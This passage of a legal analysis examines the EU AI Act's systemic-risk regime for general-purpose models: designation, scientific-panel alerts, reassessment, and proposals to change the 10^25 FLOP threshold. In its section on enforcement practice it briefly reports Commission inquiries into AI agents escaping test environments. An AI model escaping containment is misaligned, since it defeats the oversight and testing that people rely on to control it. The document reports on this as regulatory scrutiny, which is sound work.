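Röttger and colleagues think reach can legally be taken into account, but not necessarily on its own. The harder case is a model with 20 million European users and mediocre capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) and recital 111 both support designating it, because the article refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the high-impact models, and the recital also treats a significant market impact through reach as an alternative to capability.

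Article 3(65) supports the opposite reading, since it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission relies on this definition when it allows providers to rebut the presumption by showing that their models are not among the most capable. It would be awkward for the Commission to then designate a model that had none of those capabilities.

A court would probably try to give the words "or an impact" some effect, so a designation based mainly on reach could survive. It would be more likely to survive if the model were reasonably close to the frontier than if it were years behind. Röttger and colleagues found that the four risks singled out in the third draft of the Code of Practice all came from frontier capabilities, while bias and threats to democracy were among the secondary considerations. The Commission has less reason to designate a model for its reach if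 the resulting duties mostly concern other dangers.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) ("the Implementing Regulation") sets out how the panel works.

The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the European Free Trade Association countries in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. The Commission appointed the first 60 on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*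 (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. The European Commission's list also includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice, and Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on the studies of capability and modification.

#### Grounds and contents

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

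Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground. If the panel suspects that a provider has secretly trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, its alert would rest on the second ground and lead more naturally to a designation under Article 52(1). This matters little in practice because the Commission can use what it learns from any alert to act on its own initiative.

#### The vote and what follows

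An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many take part. The panel may first ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but a third of the members, or 20, must support this, and the AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel may therefore have to work from public evidence. That could be enough for an alert about capabilities, which outsiders can test, but is much less likely to be enough for one about reach.

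The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce risks. If it decides to use none of them, it closes the alert. Otherwise, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, and the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures. The process can take longer than two weeks in practice, because the AI Office may ask the panel for more details, and the alert does not count as complete until the AI Office receives them.

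Designation is not on this list. The AI Office must react to an alert within two weeks, but the Commission does not have to decide by then, or ever, whether the model belongs in the class. Article 90 and the Implementing Regulation also do not require anyone to tell the provider about the alert. The provider's first sign of it may be a request for information about the model's capabilities or users. A provider that receives such a request should update its Annex XIII records.

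The panel has had this power only since 2 August 2026, when Article 90 began to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

### Asking for reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

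If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can first request reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider can make its next request on 1 June 2028. Article 52(5) does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime or set a deadline for an answer. The Commission must take the request into account, but it does not have to reassess the model. If it declines to reassess, the text does not make clear whether a second waiting period starts.

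The word "new" excludes arguments that the provider could have made when it was designated. A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has to challenge it in the EU's General Court. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union normally allows two months for this, so the deadline passes well before the first reassessment is possible.

A provider's best new reasons for reassessment will usually be a loss of users or the progress of its rivals, because the model's parameters, data and compute will not have decreased. If the Commission designated a model mainly because 15,000 European businesses used it, and only 2,000 still do, the provider has a good case. It should have kept monthly user figures from before the designation, because a single low number does not show a change.

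Safeguards are a weaker argument. The Commission refuses to consider mitigations when a provider contests the presumption, and it would probably do the same here, although the Guidelines do not address the point. Removing a tool is harder to classify as either a safeguard or a change in the model, because it reduces risk but access to tools is also one of the Annex XIII criteria. A provider that permanently removes a model's ability to run code could reasonably present this as a change in the model.

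### When rivals overtake a model above the threshold

Most systemic-risk models probably enter the class through their compute, without designation, and Article 52(5) does not cover them. Suppose a provider notified the Commission in 2026 of a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP that was only 0.2 units behind the best on the capability index by Ho and colleagues. The provider had no realistic case against the presumption, so it filed no arguments. If the best models continue to improve by 0.55 units a year, this model will be about 1.3 units behind in 2028. The provider of a new model with the same compute and the same 1.3-unit gap would then have a strong rebuttal, but the first provider had to file its arguments "with" its 2026 notification.

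Now suppose the Commission had designated a second model, trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, in 2026, and that by 2028 it is as far behind as the first. Its provider can request reassessment. The first model's provider has no procedure for leaving the class, even though the two models may be equally capable and popular.

#### Whether the gap is deliberate

One argument for keeping the older model in the class is that it can still do everything it could do in 2026, including helping someone attack a power grid if it could do so then. Another is that its compute remains an objective reason for the classification, whereas a designation rests on an assessment that can go out of date.

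The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, and by that standard the older model no longer qualifies. Concern about absolute danger would also apply to the designated model, which can leave the class. EU law generally requires similar cases to be treated similarly unless there is an objective reason for the difference, and a strong enough reason is hard to find here. The lack of an equivalent exit for models classified by compute looks more like an oversight than a choice. A court would still find it difficult to read those models into Article 52(5), because the paragraph refers explicitly to Article 52(4).

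#### Possible ways out

The most promising route is a second notification with new arguments. Nothing in Article 52 forbids one, and the Guidelines require a provider to notify again when the facts behind an accepted rebuttal change. If new facts can return a model to the class, it would be odd if they could never justify removing it. The Commission could answer that Article 52(1) ties notification to the moment when a model meets the condition, and that this moment has passed. But even a refusal might help a provider whose model entered the class automatically. That provider has no decision to challenge, and a reasoned refusal could give it one to bring to court.

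A bolder provider could stop complying with the systemic-risk obligations without waiting for a decision. Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, so a model that entered the class without a decision can perhaps leave it the same way. This is a bad idea for any provider that could not withstand losing the dispute, because the presumption still applies and the Commission could fine the provider if it disagreed.

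The provider can also withdraw the model. The Commission regards a model's lifecycle as covering its development, availability and use, so the continuing duties should no longer apply once nobody can use it. This works for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, but not for one whose weights have been published, because the provider cannot get them back.

If the Commission raised the compute threshold by delegated act, the presumption would no longer apply to models below it, but providers cannot count on this happening.

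Until one of these routes succeeds, the provider may be able to reduce its burden. Under the Guidelines, risk measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", so a model far behind the frontier should normally need less testing than one at the frontier. This helps open-source developers less than others, because they cannot use their documentation exemptions while the model is in the class.

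The gap makes the first notification more important. A provider with a plausible case should include it in that notification, along with its best forecasts, because further progress by rivals would not normally lead the Commission to reconsider a case it has accepted.

### Practice up to December 2026

During the first year of Chapter V, the AI Office relied on informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where talks were not enough.

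The AI Office used those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests were more likely sent on the earlier date, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and he writes from experience with them. The 29th may be the day the requests became public. It was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post from that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

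Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 20 companies were asked about copyright and about 10, those with the most advanced models, were asked about safety. Her figures fit better with the total of more than 30 that the Commission confirmed on 1 September. The recipients included Chinese companies.

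According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. This implies that the AI Office has its own working list of these providers. Virkkunen's figure of about ten companies is the best public indication of the list's length.

Since then, the Commission has concentrated on what the most advanced models do rather than on which models belong in the class. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their AI agents' escapes from test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre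 incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible but announced none. The AI Office has also invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models and staff (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

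As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a designation under either paragraph, a qualified alert or a request for reassessment. This is weak evidence that none exists. The Implementing Regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential matters, but does not require publication of alerts. The Commission also has little need to designate models while those of the leading developers pass the compute threshold.

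Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission does not seem to have done so. The provision sets no deadline and protects trade secrets, and an entry could reveal that a developer had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies that modify a model need the list because, if they cannot estimate the model's original compute, they must use a fallback limit that is a hundred times higher for models in the systemic-risk class. Without the list, they have to ask the original developer which limit applies.

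## How the threshold itself may change

A provider with no other way out of the systemic-risk class may still leave it if the Commission raises the compute threshold. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new regulation, and governments and researchers have urged it to do so since 2025. As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

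In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for all "foundation models", as it then called them, regardless of training compute. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 was a compromise, with light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

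The Commission said that month that the figure captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The threshold was therefore just below the world's best models. An American executive order of October 2023 had used 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had reached, so its reporting requirement applied to future models, while the EU's figure covered models already in use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

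The negotiators expected their figure to age, and recital 111 asks for adjustments over time to reflect technological and industrial change.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024, researchers argued about whether regulators should use compute at all. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, called compute thresholds short-sighted in her essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If regulators used thresholds anyway, she wanted the thresholds to change as the field did.

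Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defended it as an initial filter because regulators can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and closer evaluation, and the results help decide which safeguards a model needs.

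Treating compute as a filter answers the objection that it cannot show how dangerous a model is, because a filter does not need to. It is a weaker answer to the problem of small, capable models, which fall below the threshold and are not evaluated. The Commission can designate those models under the AI Act, but it has to find them first. The Act's threshold is also more than a filter, because a provider above it must secure its model and report serious incidents from the first day, even if later tests find little risk.

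Lennart Heim also co-wrote the JRC compute study of 2025, in which Erben and colleagues accepted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened but still considered compute the best proxy before a model's release. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP but conceded that there was no clear answer to where it should be. The right figure depends on whether regulators want to study each new generation of models as it arrives or to cover every model that reaches a given level of capability.

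### The Commission's review

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already contains one. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of EU digital law, and the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the threshold.

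An internal Commission note from early 2026 apparently made a "compute-threshold review" one of that year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the Commission's list, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The review might not lead to a change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

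No delegated act, draft or public consultation on the threshold appears to have followed by December 2026. In November, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

The Guidelines also seem to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission has promised to review them "as necessary", and a revision could matter almost as much as a new threshold. The Guidelines cannot change the figure in the Act, but they affect what providers count towards it. For example, if a new annex expressly included reinforcement-learning rollouts, a provider that had left them out could cross the threshold. Parliament and the Council would have no formal power to block such a revision.

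### How a delegated act works

The threshold is one of the few parts of the Act that the Commission can adapt on its own (ITM, 2025). Article 51(3) requires it to do so, but only "when necessary" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which leaves the Commission considerable discretion over timing.

The Commission drafts the delegated act and, under Article 97, must consult experts chosen by each member state before adopting it. Under recital 111, the AI Office should also involve scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment as well. After adopting the act, it sends the text to the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Each can only accept or reject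 the new figure, not amend it.

If the Commission published a draft on 1 February 2027 and adopted it on 1 April, the objection period would end on 1 July, or on 1 October with an extension. The act could then enter into force within a few weeks. A provider would have roughly five to nine months' warning from the draft, and at least three from adoption unless Parliament and the Council both declared early that they would not object. Article 97 has no urgent procedure that would let the Commission act before consulting.

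That is enough warning for most training runs, but not always for ordering the hardware they need. The JRC compute study therefore suggests that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds. A company ordering chips in early 2027 could then see whether regulators expected the threshold to be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by the time it finished its model.

### What a new figure would hold constant

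The Act gives two reasons for adjusting the threshold, and they support opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because a run of 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper and more common. So the right adjustment depends on what the threshold is meant to hold constant.

The table applies yearly rates from Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI and the JRC compute study to the three years since the political agreement. The results are only illustrative, because none of these rates is certain or constant.

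| What stays as it was in December 2023 | Yearly change | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a model at the threshold | Divide by 6 | 5×10^22 |
| Hardware cost of reaching the threshold | Multiply by 1.49 | 3.3×10^25 |
| Position relative to the trend in the largest runs | Multiply by 4 to 5 | 6.4×10^26 to 1.25×10^27 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and neither would work as a threshold. At 5×10^22 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold would be below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. At 6.4×10^26 FLOP, it would be above the largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates, so no publicly known model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

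### The case for 10^26

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, and a threshold set just below GPT-4 no longer identifies those. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that earlier generations of models above 10^25 FLOP would otherwise take up the time of a regulator with few staff. They add that society may adapt to a given level of capability, for example by using other AI models for defence, which would make models at that level less risky.

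Based on public data, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover too few models to meet their target, since Epoch AI's list has only three above it. That list ends in mid-2025 and more models have probably passed 10^26 since then, so the higher threshold may suit 2027 better than it suited 2025.

The argument from capacity also depends on what the AI Office does with each model. Classification places duties on the provider, and nothing in the Act obliges the AI Office itself to evaluate every classified model. The AI Office is also paying for outside help. ITPro reports that a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini will develop evaluation tools for cyber risks and carry out technical assessments on demand. This makes the staff shortage less pressing, at least for cyber risks.

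Industry's main complaint is cost. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying that smaller developers would find the expense harder to absorb than large laboratories would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The same argument applies in the EU, but only to fairly well-funded companies. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $14 million if a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Most independent developers can't afford that, but many start-ups can, and the price will fall as hardware improves.

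GPT-5 is the best argument against raising the threshold. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, and both used less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore not have covered OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, and under the Guidelines OpenAI would not have had to notify the Commission.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds will stop working as an early warning if developers keep improving existing base models through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, but OpenAI's shift to a smaller model with more post-training is at least a partial sign.

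### The case for a lower threshold

Training a dangerous model with less compute does not make it safer. If regulators care about a model's absolute capabilities, they have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, or increasingly capable models will stay below it.

Erben and colleagues take this argument seriously but would lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would also cover many older models that used their compute less efficiently. Regulators could exclude these by adding a condition, such as the date of development, but this would make the rule much more complicated. They prefer to deal with capable small models by other means, and the Act provides two, designation and new benchmarks. Benchmarks seem a better answer to efficient training than a lower threshold, because any reduction relies on an average rate of progress that individual developers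 may exceed.

A reduction would also raise the question of when the two-week notification period starts. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5×10^24 FLOP, a released model at 8×10^24 FLOP would come under the presumption even if its provider changed nothing. The period could begin on the day the Commission adopts the act, but Parliament or the Council might still reject it. The end of the objection period is a more sensible starting point, since the provider then knows that the lower threshold will apply.

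### A threshold that follows the largest run

The Commission could tie the threshold to the largest training run instead of choosing a new number every few years. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known run. Epoch AI's latest public estimate for that run is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which would put the threshold at about 5×10^25. EconoTimes, without giving a source, associates leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, which would put it at about 10^26. A model trained with 7×10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold only under Epoch AI's estimate.

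The main advantage of a threshold set relative to the largest training run is that it should keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's median projection, 11 models released in 2030 will have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, close to the number that Erben and colleagues want to capture. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a total of 235 models by then.

Such a rule would reward strategic disclosure. A laboratory could lift the threshold to 2×10^26 FLOP by announcing a run of 2×10^27, which would free its own smaller models from the presumption. It could also hold the threshold down for everyone else by keeping its largest run secret. Providers would have trouble planning, because their duties would depend on a competitor's next release. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier training compute to make the rule more robust, but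 the table above shows a problem with the trend too. A rule based on compute also doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms.

It is doubtful whether a delegated act could introduce a self-adjusting formula. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds, and a formula is arguably a threshold. But EU law requires rules to be clear enough for companies to know their obligations, and a formula based on the size of rivals' training runs would depend on figures that are often trade secrets. The Commission could solve this by publishing the resulting threshold at regular intervals, though each new figure might then need its own delegated act.

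The same difficulty affects the reviews that Erben and colleagues propose. In their summary, they recommend a review every six months. In the main text, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster and would give companies fewer fixed dates to plan around. Under Article 97, one change takes about four months even if the Commission adopts the delegated act as soon as public comments close. If the threshold changed twice a year, providers would face a pending proposal most of the time.

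### A classified model at 3×10^25

A provider might train a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission in 2026 and file no arguments against the presumption. If a delegated act then raised the threshold to 10^26 on 1 September 2027, the model would have less than a third of the compute needed for the presumption.

The provider would argue that its model left the class that day. No decision ever placed it there, and the legal ground for presuming that it had high-impact capabilities no longer exists. This argument is convincing if the model is far behind the most advanced ones. But Article 51(1)(a) still covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, so a model close to the frontier would remain in the class. The new threshold would mainly shift the burden of proof. Before September, the provider had to show that its model was not among the most advanced, and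 afterwards the Commission would have to show that it was.

The position is different if the Commission has already taken a decision about the model:

| How the model was classified | What the new threshold changes | The provider's next step |
|---|---|---|
| By compute, with no arguments filed | The presumption ends | Ask the AI Office to confirm that the model has left the class |
| By compute, after the Commission rejected the provider's arguments | The presumption ends, but the rejection still stands | Ask the Commission to withdraw its decision |
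| By designation after a missed notification | The designation still stands | Ask for withdrawal, with no right to reassessment |
| By designation under Annex XIII | The designation still stands, because it did not depend on the presumption | Request reassessment after six months |

In the second row, the provider that contested the presumption could be worse off than the one that accepted it, because the contesting provider now has a decision against it. That would be odd, and the Commission would have little reason to defend a rejection based on the old threshold, but Article 52 does not require it to reopen the case.

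The Act does not settle how a provider withdraws a notification, or whether a raised threshold excuses earlier breaches. If this provider had failed to report a serious incident in March 2027, the Commission could probably still fine it, because the duty to report applied at the time. A provider that had never notified might invoke Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which offenders benefit from a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. That article concerns criminal offences, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to these fines or treat a higher threshold as a lighter penalty.

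The Commission could answer some of these questions in the delegated act by stating whether the new threshold applies to models already in the class, and from what date. Timing matters most for models released before August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied by then, Meta might never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for one of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. To meet that date with a full three-month objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the end of April 2027.

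Raising the threshold would also affect companies that modify models. If a company cannot estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the Guidelines treat it as the model's provider once its modification uses more than one third of the compute threshold. If that fraction stayed the same, the limit would rise from 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^25 FLOP. A company could then more than double the compute behind a 3×10^25 FLOP model without becoming its provider under that test, so the Commission would have to revise the Guidelines along with the threshold.
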